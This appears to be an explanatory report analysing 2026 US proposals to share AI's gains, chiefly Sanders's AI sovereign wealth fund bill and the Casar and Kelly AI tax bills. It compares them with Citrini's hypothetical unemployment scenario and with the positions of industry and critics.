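On 18 June 2026, almost four months after Citrini published its scenario, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the federal government half of every large AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump had already spoken favourably of sharing AI's gains with the public, though on much milder terms. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

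### Who would owe the tax

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four kinds of business count: AI data centres, the chips and other equipment that go into them, advanced robots, and AI models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. This definition covers much more than the largest AI companies, which Sanders presents as the target of the tax. It includes any business with "activities related to" data centres, which could include the companies that build them. A data centre with more than 20 megawatts of power and liquid cooling qualifies even if it runs no AI, so a large bitcoin mine might owe half its shares.

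The obligation would also start abruptly at the threshold. A start-up with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a 50% ownership stake.

Companies with other lines of business would first have to move their AI operations into a separate company with its own directors and no joint ventures outside AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would give them 90 days to do this. By comparison, AT&T had almost two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s.

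The bill would make large business customers report whom they buy from, to catch AI companies that don't come forward. The senator's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the threshold for such purchases at $25 million a year. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%. Moving its headquarters abroad would usually not exempt a company. It would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its new country.

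### Paying a tax in new shares

The company would issue new shares to the Treasury instead of paying cash. Suppose it has 100 million shares worth $1,000 each, or $100 billion in all. It issues another 100 million to the Treasury, which then holds half. If nothing else changes, each share falls to $500 and the old shareholders lose $50 billion. If a company has several classes of shares, the Treasury would get half of each, including those that give some founders extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

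Sanders described this to the Senate as a "one-time" tax, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. That is only partly right, because whenever the company later issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number. The rule also covers employees' shares, so a company that awarded an engineer $100,000 of stock would have to give the government another $100,000 of stock.

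This second charge could do more harm than the first. Suppose the company in the example now sells $10 billion of new shares to investors. It is then worth $110 billion, and the matching shares keep the government's half at $55 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves $45 billion for the original owners, who had $50 billion before. For the original owners to break even, the company would have to use the $10 billion to create $20 billion of value, and many sound projects would not create that much. A profitable company could avoid the charge by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but a developer that loses money depends on selling shares.

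### Votes and board seats

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury would run the fund. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own AI shares, and could not work for a covered company in the two years before their term or the five years after it.

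Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but when one party controls both chambers, as often happens, the opposition would have no list of its own. It would have to rely on the four-member limit and on the leaders' duty to consult senior members of the relevant committees.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority. It could usually pass what it wanted too, since some private shareholders never vote. The bill also requires it to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At a company where the candidates with the most votes win, the commission could elect the whole board.

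Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

The bill bars the commission from using its votes in a way that has the effect of coordinating competing companies, which fits badly with Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. If the commission made OpenAI delay a model for safety reasons and then did the same at Anthropic, a court might well call that coordination. If it slowed only one of them, customers would move to the other.

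### The $7 trillion estimate and the $1,000 payment

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That amount is consistent with a 5% payout, which would total $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

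A $7 trillion fund implies that the covered companies are worth a combined $14 trillion, and the best-known AI developers account for little of that. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), and Fortune put Anthropic at $965 billion. Half of each company would add up to about $0.9 trillion, and half of Nvidia, valued at roughly $5 trillion, would add $2.5 trillion. Much of the rest would have to come from the AI businesses that large technology companies split off, which have no market price yet. The estimate also uses share prices at the time, which would probably fall if a law gave the government half the votes.

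The payment is less certain than the press release suggests. The bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Congress would have to pass another law to release the money, and could use it for health care, education or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's dividend varies for much the same reason.

For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since private shareholders would receive the other half. That is 5% of the companies' value, whereas most large American technology companies pay out less than 1% or nothing. The commission's directors could push for bigger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to invest.

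The alternative is to sell shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund is so large that it could do this regularly without losing influence. That seems too optimistic. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. Even 47.5% would be too little to block the private owners if they voted together.

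Sanders's office points out that if AI shares fell, the companies, not the government, would bear the loss. But if the fund lost 38%, as the S&P 500 does in Citrini's scenario, the annual payment would drop to about $640. The bill's average covers only the months of a single fiscal year, so the cut would come much sooner than under Alaska's five-year average.

### Comparison with the scenario's law

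Citrini gave its Shared AI Prosperity Act a purpose and almost no terms.

| Question | Shared AI Prosperity Act | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| What would the public own? | Something between a wealth fund and a royalty | Shares, with no royalty |
| How much? | Not stated | Half of all shares, including later issues |
| In which companies? | "Intelligence infrastructure", with no definition or names | Those with over $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips, large models or robots |
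| What control would it have? | None mentioned | Half the votes, and as many directors as those votes can elect |
| How would households be paid? | Dividends would fund transfers | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress agrees |
| Why act? | AI has cut jobs and tax revenue | The public's work trained the models, and a few billionaires control them |

The largest difference is control, since Citrini described only a way to share money.

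The timing also differs. In the scenario, Congress is still debating the law when unemployment has passed 10%. Sanders would take the shares in advance, so the public would already hold them if income shifted from workers to owners. The $350 billion would cover almost 90% of the $400 billion a year that payments to displaced workers cost in the earlier example. If it were divided among the whole population, though, the scenario's former product manager would get about $1,000 towards the $135,000 they lost.

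Neither plan would do much to capture the gains of companies that merely use AI. A bank that replaced half its staff with AI agents would owe no shares under the Sanders bill, and the public would benefit only through whatever the bank paid its AI suppliers.

### Where the bill came from

Law professors Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, and Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University had proposed an equity tax on AI companies in an academic article. They say Sanders put their idea into practice. The two plans have the same main features: an excise tax that companies pay in newly issued shares, a public trust to hold the shares, and a vote for the public.

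They begin by noting that governments nearly always collect tax in cash, although technology billionaires hold most of their wealth in shares. They argue that governments could collect tax in shares too, and cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for future oysters to grow on.

The precedent helps the bill less than they suggest. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. The companies would almost certainly sue, and a court could see a large difference between used oyster shells and half the votes in Nvidia. The case also concerned a state. Unlike a state, Congress must divide any "direct" tax, such as one on property, among the states by population, which may be why the bill describes its charge as an excise on AI activity.

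The bill's findings, the press release and the official summary don't mention Citrini, and neither do the passages of Sanders's 1 June floor speech that Leddy quotes. The argument for the bill also differs from the scenario's. According to the findings, AI is a public resource made from people's books, songs, code and conversations, and "oligarchs" have essentially stolen that work. The argument doesn't involve the shrinking tax base, which is the reason for both imagined laws in the scenario. The findings do cite Alaska's dividends and proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk. The scenario, which millions of people read, may still have influenced the bill indirectly by making Congress more receptive, but these documents contain no sign of that.

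### R Street on break-ups and capital

Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman criticised the bill four days after its introduction, in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They argue that many companies could not separate their AI from the rest of the business because nearly all of their services now contain it, and that separation would cut off the profits from other products that pay for AI research. They expect the bill to affect Dell, IBM, Tesla and Waymo as well as the leading AI developers.

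This objection is strong, especially given the 90-day deadline. Google's search engine uses the same models and data centres that Google rents to customers, so someone would have to decide which company got them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a design that would avoid this problem, although they suggest it for a different purpose. They estimate that if every company on the US stock exchanges handed over 2% of its shares, the government would have a fund worth $1 trillion. A rate of 14% would match Sanders's $7 trillion. Nobody would have to define AI or break up a company, and the fund would gain from the banks and retailers that use AI as well as from its makers, but the public would have much less say over AI developers than under the Sanders bill.

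Thierer and Thielman also argue that the leading developers have no profits to share. They cite leaked accounts in which OpenAI's operating loss was 237% (presumably of revenue) in 2024 and 160% in 2025, and a price war that includes cheap Chinese models. They misread the bill when they say the tax would fall on gross receipts and take money the companies need for research. Receipts only determine whether a company is covered, and paying in new shares takes no cash from it.

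Their underlying worry is still valid despite the mistake. A company with losses that large has to keep raising money, and the matching-share rule would make that very expensive for its owners. Chinese competitors would face no such rule. Congress could solve much of this problem by dropping the rule and letting new investors dilute the government's stake along with those of other shareholders. Over time, the public would own less than half of each company, but the companies could grow more easily.

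### Schneier on mixing profit with the public interest

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the earlier proposal for a fee on AI-generated words, agrees with Bernie Sanders that the concentration of power among technology billionaires is a problem. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders call it AI's most urgent risk. They want the public to have more influence over AI and more of the money. They don't reject a wealth fund outright, but they think it would make the government behave like an investor. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double too, so the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private shareholder. They add that American public pension funds have rarely used their shares in the public interest, because their legal duty to earn returns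 comes first.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote this six days before the bill appeared. The bill addresses their point about pension funds by giving the commission and its directors a legal duty to pursue public goals and letting them put those goals ahead of profit. But a safety rule that cut the fund's value by 10% would still lower the annual payment by about $100 a person. That might not turn many voters against the rule, but the companies could use it to argue against the rule.

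Schneier and Nathan Sanders would pursue the two goals, money and influence, separately. They would raise money through taxes, such as a token tax or Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use. For influence, they propose a "public option", meaning AI models that governments build and run, which private companies would have to match to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public universities developed using properly licensed data.

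The separation is sensible, but the second half looks weak. Schneier and Nathan Sanders admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the leading models on performance. Few customers would leave a much better private model for it, so it would put little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic. A government could build a stronger model, but that would use up much of the tax revenue. Ordinary regulation, which Schneier and Nathan Sanders also support, would influence the companies more directly than a public model or a seat on the board.

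### How far OpenAI and Anthropic support a public fund

The bill's findings state that industry leaders support an AI sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI has come closest to that position with its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which called for a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". AI companies would provide part of the initial money. The fund would invest across the AI economy and pay its returns directly to citizens.

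OpenAI shares Citrini's concern about the budget. According to *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company warned that AI could erode the payroll taxes behind Social Security and other programmes. It proposed taxing corporate income and capital gains more and wages less, and raised the possibility of a tax on automated labour, but did not specify a corporate tax rate. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment dismissed OpenAI's paper as public relations to cover for a lack of regulation. The immediate follow-up was small, with OpenAI offering research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, Tech Policy Press reports.

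Anthropic's support is more conditional than the findings imply. They quote it as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund, but eight days before Sanders introduced the bill, Anthropic (2026) published an economic framework in which such a fund is only one candidate for the worst case. The framework has three tiers:

1. At about 5% unemployment, the government would give Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance, and tax credits to firms that retrain staff instead of dismissing them.
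2. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefit and help people who had used it up. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace at which firms replace workers.
3. Above any previous peak, the government might need a basic income, AI wealth funds or shares for workers. It could pay for them with higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes or a levy on AI use.

Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third tier, but says it is willing to pay its fair share. It makes almost the same argument as Citrini about the shrinking tax base.

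The scenario's 10.2% unemployment would fall in the second tier, so Anthropic's response would consist mostly of longer benefits and retraining, which the scenario treats as inadequate. The first tier's wage insurance would help people who return to work on lower pay, although Anthropic wants to limit its amount and duration. Of Anthropic's current recommendations, the investment accounts come closest to a public claim. Anthropic acknowledges that they would take years to grow, and it doesn't say how many shares AI companies should contribute.

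On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, the government could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Some headlines made this sound like an offer to pay immediately. Anthropic's actual commitments included neither a tax nor a public stake. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that the company committed $200 million to research on economic policies, including trials, and $150 million to a fellowship programme.

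A third industry leader, Elon Musk, called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques, which would give the public money rather than shares.

### Trump and OpenAI's offer of 5%

After Sanders announced the plan, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met him in Washington. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, Altman agreed in principle with some public ownership, but Fortune (2026) reports that he and Sanders did not agree on 50%.

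Altman had already raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in early 2025, about a year before Citrini's memo. In June 2026 Trump confirmed the talks and said the public could "essentially become a partner", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On 10 June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public, and that the public would become "very rich" if they did. He repeated the idea later that month, and the title of Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*, quotes him. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

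In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the stake paid out 5% a year, as in the Sanders bill, each person would get about $6 a year. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to donate similar stakes, according to *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026). If every company covered by the Sanders bill did so, the annual payment would be about $100 per person.

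OpenAI would probably want something in return. According to Сизов, the Financial Times's sources said the gift was meant to secure good relations with the administration. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial stake when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware noted that Washington had delayed GPT-5.6 just days before news of the gift. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

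Bearer-Friend and Polcz go further and call a voluntary stake a form of corruption. They expect such deals to produce non-voting shares on undisclosed terms, and warn that a later administration could undo them. They also argue that a tax would suit the companies better, because a law applies to everyone and is harder to change than an arrangement with one president. The companies had reason to want predictability, since Anthropic had recently had to take its Fable model offline on the government's orders. Few executives would give up half of their company for it, but the argument is more persuasive for a smaller tax. If Congress required 5% of every large AI company, the public would get the same stake that OpenAI offered, and no company could ask for a favour in exchange.

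The administration has already made such deals with individual companies. In August 2025 it converted grants to the chip maker Intel into a 9.9% stake, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences. The government has therefore tried both ends of Citrini's range on a small scale, a public stake and a royalty-like payment, though neither deal sends money to households.

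A fund that did would probably need approval from Congress. Trump ordered a plan for one in 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, says that no formal fund exists and that a president can't create one by executive order. The talks with OpenAI were still at a very early stage in July, and neither side had announced a deal by early December.

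## The Casar and Kelly bills: taxing AI to pay for jobs and benefits

Two other bills from 2026 are closer than the Sanders bill to the scenario's Transition Economy Act because they would tax the use of AI and spend the money on people who need work. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August. Its official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage" and a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September.

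### How the Casar bill taxes tokens and sales

The tax covers companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run. According to a summary by a legislation tracker, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would calculate two amounts a year and pay the larger:

- the market value of the tokens it processed, multiplied by a token rate that starts at 2%
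- its receipts from AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, multiplied by a transaction rate that starts at 3%

The bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The tax depends on the tokens' value, not their number. A company that cut text into pieces twice as large would therefore gain nothing, because it would process half as many tokens, each worth twice as much.

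Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that taxing the higher amount stops companies from gaming the system by redefining the token. The token calculation probably matters more for AI that companies give away. The 2% rate produces the larger tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company received, so a company that charges the market price for everything will always owe more under the 3% rate.

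Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services at market prices and owes $300 million. It then adds AI to a free search engine and processes tokens worth another $8 billion there. Its sales haven't changed, but its tokens are now worth $18 billion, so it owes $360 million. A company can reduce what it owes under a tax on spending by bundling AI with something else, and counting the value of tokens partly prevents this. But officials would have to price tokens that nobody bought, and prices for different models vary about a hundredfold.

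Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a separate rule for open models, under which the company that deploys the model owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that replaced clerks with an open model would therefore owe tax, but not much. If the bank had been paying an AI company $1 million a year, the AI company would have owed $30,000 on the sale. An open model that costs 90% less would process tokens worth $100,000, and the bank would presumably owe 2% of that, or $2,000. The bank could also try to avoid the tax by arguing that it adopted the model to improve its service and that the job cuts came later.

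The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses but not ordinary business purchases, so the economists' case against taxing inputs fully applies to it.

### A rate that follows unemployment

The tax rates depend on U-4, an official unemployment measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November 2026. The bill's lowest tax rates apply up to a U-4 of 5%, so companies would now pay 2% or 3%.

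Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on its token use.

At 3%, the tax would raise $3 billion from the $100 billion market in the earlier examples, if nobody bought less because of it. The bill requires jobs of at least 30 hours a week, with health cover comparable to that of federal employees. At an assumed $20 an hour, a 30-hour job pays $31,200 a year, and health insurance might add $10,000 to its cost. The $3 billion would pay for about 73,000 of these jobs, not counting supervisors or materials.

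Both rates rise with U-4 once it exceeds 5%, so they would be higher at the scenario's 10.2% unemployment than they are today. They would have to be much higher to pay for jobs for the ten million extra unemployed, which would cost $412 billion a year on the same assumptions. A 3% tax would raise that much only if AI sales were almost $14 trillion. Even with sales of $2 trillion, the rate would have to be about 21%.

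The rising rate addresses the problem Citrini described, in which revenue falls as more people need help. For illustration, if AI sales doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion and the transaction rate tripled from 3% to 9%, revenue would grow from $3 billion to $18 billion. A tax on wages would raise less in the same economy. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses, and the country will have a plan if it is right.

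Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a plan that Senator Brian Schatz was preparing in February. It would have triggered an automatic government response only once unemployment had been above 5.5% for two quarters, alongside a separate tax on AI companies' revenue. Casar's tax would already be in place when a crisis began, so tax officials would have some practice collecting it.

### What the tax would do in a recession

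Governments usually avoid raising taxes in a recession, because people and firms are already cutting back. Revenue from the AI tax would go straight to people who had been out of work and would probably spend most of it, so overall demand could well rise. AI customers would still pay more during the recession. At a 9% rate, the scenario's $200-a-month agent would cost $218.

The extra $18 would not save the product manager's job. Linking the tax to unemployment also gives an employer little reason to avoid layoffs, because one company's decision barely changes the national unemployment rate, and every AI company and its customers share the cost of any tax increase.

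Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. When the pandemic pushed it to almost 15% in April 2020, AI companies would have faced a much higher tax under this bill. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would help in a case like that. But a government might also call mass unemployment from AI an emergency, and suspending the tax would then cut off the money for public jobs just when people needed them.

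U-4 also doesn't count people who have moved into worse jobs, so a country could lose many of its good jobs without triggering a higher rate. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and temporary jobs. The bill doesn't use those figures as a trigger, though they might work better than U-4.

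### Public jobs instead of cash

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration. The name recalls the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in the 1930s. The new agency would instead award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. A human would have to do the main duties of each job, so a town couldn't use its grant to buy AI. Workers would get at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20% of the fund each year could pay for training.

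The scenario's Transition Economy Act would send cash to displaced workers but create no jobs. Casar rejects that approach, telling the New York Times that he found a small universal basic income "dystopic" and that most Americans want to contribute. He also dismissed relying on training alone, which he compared to swimming lessons on the Titanic.

Jobs have some advantages over cash in the scenario. Nobody has to prove that AI caused a layoff, because the programme helps anyone it hires, including graduates who have never had a job. The public gets new homes or child care in return. The government also recovers some of the money through payroll taxes, which come to about $4,800 on a $31,200 wage and don't apply to most cash transfers.

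But cash would reach people faster, because a grant programme needs rules, applications and local managers before anyone starts work. Ten million jobs would also be three times the original WPA's peak. And the jobs might do little for the people at the centre of Citrini's story, such as the former product manager, who already earns $45,000 from driving and would take a pay cut to work for $31,200.

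Another problem with the financing is that the agency would give priority to permanent, full-time jobs, but the tax rate falls when unemployment does. If a recession ended and revenue dropped by two-thirds, a city that had hired 300 care workers would have to find other money to pay 200 of them. Temporary jobs would suit this tax better, although they would be worse jobs.

Casar had argued for a token tax and a Roosevelt-style jobs programme in May 2026 in The American Prospect, a political magazine, where he warned of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. In the press release for the bill, he attributes that forecast to Amodei and doesn't mention Citrini. He also cites layoffs that had already happened at technology companies, law firms and banks.

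### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers in September 2025, five months before Citrini published its memo. *Kelly Releases AI for America* announced a roadmap centred on an "AI Horizon Fund", to be funded by contributions from leading AI companies. The announcement mentioned up to 12 million job transitions by 2030, as demand for labour grew in some fields and shrank in others. That is a much milder prospect than the scenario's, because most of those people could presumably find other jobs. The roadmap also dealt with electricity costs and public trust in AI.

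The 2026 bill turns the contributions into three taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The taxes would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. Kelly's office did not immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise.

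The tax on AI use is oddly designed. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill prices "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words of plain English. If the tax counts what a model generates, a five-megabyte picture would be taxed 500 times as much as a legal memo of that length, although generating the memo is more likely to replace work done by an office worker. A company could also reduce its tax by compressing its files. Casar's use of market value avoids both problems.

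The excess-profits tax resembles Shah's proposed windfall tax and would collect nothing from developers that lose money. The advertising tax would be more dependable at first, because companies such as Google and Meta already earn a lot from advertising. For example, a 3% tax on $250 billion of advertising would raise $7.5 billion a year and repay the $30 billion in four years if the fund spent none of the revenue. But in the scenario, consumers stop spending, and advertisers would probably cut their budgets. Revenue from the tax on AI use is the most likely of the three to grow as workers lose their jobs.

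Kelly would spend the money on grants for paid service jobs leading to careers that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence. The fund would also support small businesses and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. Most states now aim to replace about half of that wage, up to a cap, and some pay for fewer than 26 weeks.

Without a cap, the scenario's product manager would receive $67,500 over those 26 weeks, but nothing after starting to drive for Uber. The benefit would still be a large improvement for someone who needs a few months to find a similar job, the kind of transition Kelly expected in the roadmap.

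It would also be expensive in a crisis. If ten million people who had earned an average of $60,000 a year received it, 26 weeks at 75% of their pay would cost $225 billion, less whatever states already pay. The initial $30 billion would cover about 1.3 million of them.

Unemployment insurance normally requires a work history, so it doesn't cover graduates who can't find a first job, but the service jobs could reach them. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, singles out those jobs as a chance for entry-level workers to gain experience. The jobs may be the most useful part of the bill, since much of the weakness in office work in 2026 came from reduced hiring. Sperling also joined the press call for Casar's bill.

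| Question | Transition Economy Act | Casar bill | Kelly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is taxed? | Inference compute | Token value or AI sales, whichever yields more | AI use, excess AI profits and digital advertising |
| What other money is there? | Borrowing | None for the jobs programme | $30 billion from the Treasury, repaid later |
| What do workers get? | Cash | Public jobs and some training | Larger unemployment benefits, service jobs and business support |

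### Raising money or slowing AI

Casar wants the tax to slow job losses and pay for new jobs. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, writing for the Tax Policy Center in August, argued that these aims conflict. If the tax sharply reduces AI use, it leaves little to tax and gives up some of AI's benefits. The tax can raise a lot of money only if people keep using AI much as before.

Under the earlier formula for a $100 billion market, customers mostly pay the tax if demand responds weakly to price (an elasticity of 0.5), and mostly cut back on purchases if it responds strongly (an elasticity of 2).

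| Tax rate | Weak response: fall in AI use | Weak response: revenue | Strong response: fall in AI use | Strong response: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | $3.0 billion | 5.7% | $2.8 billion |
| 20% | 9% | $18.3 billion | 31% | $13.9 billion |
| 100% | 29% | $71 billion | 75% | $25 billion |

Casar says his tax would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate a job. But at 3%, it would close only three points of the 20-point gap that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated between taxes on labour and on software. The bill as written is mainly a way to raise money, and it would slow AI noticeably only if unemployment pushed the rate much higher.

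Patel and Gordon's conflict is sharpest inside a trust fund that receives only the AI tax. The federal budget as a whole also collects taxes from workers. A worker who earns $60,000 and pays 25% in tax brings in $15,000 a year, while a 3% tax on a $2,400 agent brings in $72. Taxing the agents that replaced 208 workers would therefore raise about as much as keeping one more worker employed. So a tax that deters some layoffs can help the budget even while its own revenue shrinks, provided that those workers would otherwise have stayed out of work.

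Kelly's bill is more clearly meant to raise money. Its taxes on advertising and excess profits don't directly make AI more expensive to use, so only its charge on AI use would discourage automation.

The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, opposes an AI excise tax and thinks it is misguided to write policy as if massive disruption were imminent. Casar's sliding rate partly addresses that objection because the tax stays low while jobs are plentiful, but AI companies would pay the 3% even if the disruption never came.

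### Other ways to tax AI

Taxing AI use is one of many options open to legislators. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes connected with data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation, and five general reforms. Casar's bill combines two of them, the AI revenue tax and the token tax. Public ownership, which the Sanders bill proposes, is also among the 34. Patel and Aparna Mathur surveyed the field again in October in the Brookings Institution's *Taxing artificial intelligence*.

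Ramzanali endorsed the Casar bill in Casar's press release. The survey makes Citrini's budget argument more cautiously, warning of "a real risk" that GDP grows while the tax base shrinks. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, while five large technology companies that profit from AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

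Several members of Congress would raise money from data centres. Senator Mark Warner's retraining bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), ties its funding to AI infrastructure expressly to avoid taxing AI use. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity use is far easier to check than token counts, but the charge would give companies a reason to build data centres abroad. Warner and Senator Ron Wyden have proposed ending immediate tax deductions for data centres, and the Tax Foundation makes a similar objection to that proposal.

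Governments have mostly enacted measures other than the taxes Casar wants. Maryland taxes digital advertising, and Chicago taxes businesses' use of cloud software. The federal government takes a 15% share of some chip sales in China, which is similar to the export fee on Ramzanali's list. Many states instead exempt data centres from sales tax.

Ramzanali cites polls in which 64% of voters in battleground states support new taxes on AI and large technology companies, and 69% of working-class voters support taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI". Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, published the 69% figure. That poll's question was about taxing employers, whereas Casar and Kelly would mostly tax the companies that supply the AI.

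Neither bill had become law by early December. Casar's had gone to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Democrats Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs and Ro Khanna co-sponsored it, while Kelly's had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. Unless Congress passes them first, both will lapse in January along with the Sanders bill.

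## The Business Times column: could a wrong story still change policy?

In March 2026, a column in Singapore's Business Times argued that Citrini's story could push governments to change policy even if it is wrong. Low unemployment in late 2026 doesn't refute that argument, because the argument is about what officials and legislators do after hearing the story. The newspaper has carried other columns on the theme. According to the summary of *If you thought the global financial crisis was bad* (29 June 2026), calming markets after a crash will be easy compared with reordering society for AI. Another column, discussed in DBS's podcast episode *Kopi Time E178*, was about whether the public sector should own a large part of the AI industry.

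### Rajan's two futures

Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago and a former governor of India's central bank, also doubted the forecast but wanted governments to prepare. In a 12 March column, Rajan (2026) called the forecast too pessimistic in some respects because most industries adopt technology slowly. Automatic telephone exchanges, for example, were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States worked until the 1980s.

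He also exaggerates Citrini's scenario, describing it as one in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. Citrini counts half of American jobs as white-collar, so losing most of them would push unemployment above 25% if those workers found no other work, compared with 10.2% in the scenario.

In other respects Rajan thinks the scenario is not pessimistic enough. The full column, republished as Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, describes two futures. In one, a few AI companies pull ahead and charge high prices. Other firms pay because AI lets them cut staff, and the former office workers compete for jobs as waiters and gardeners, which lowers pay in those jobs. In the other, the models are so alike that no AI company can charge much. The firms that use AI keep the savings, cut their prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere.

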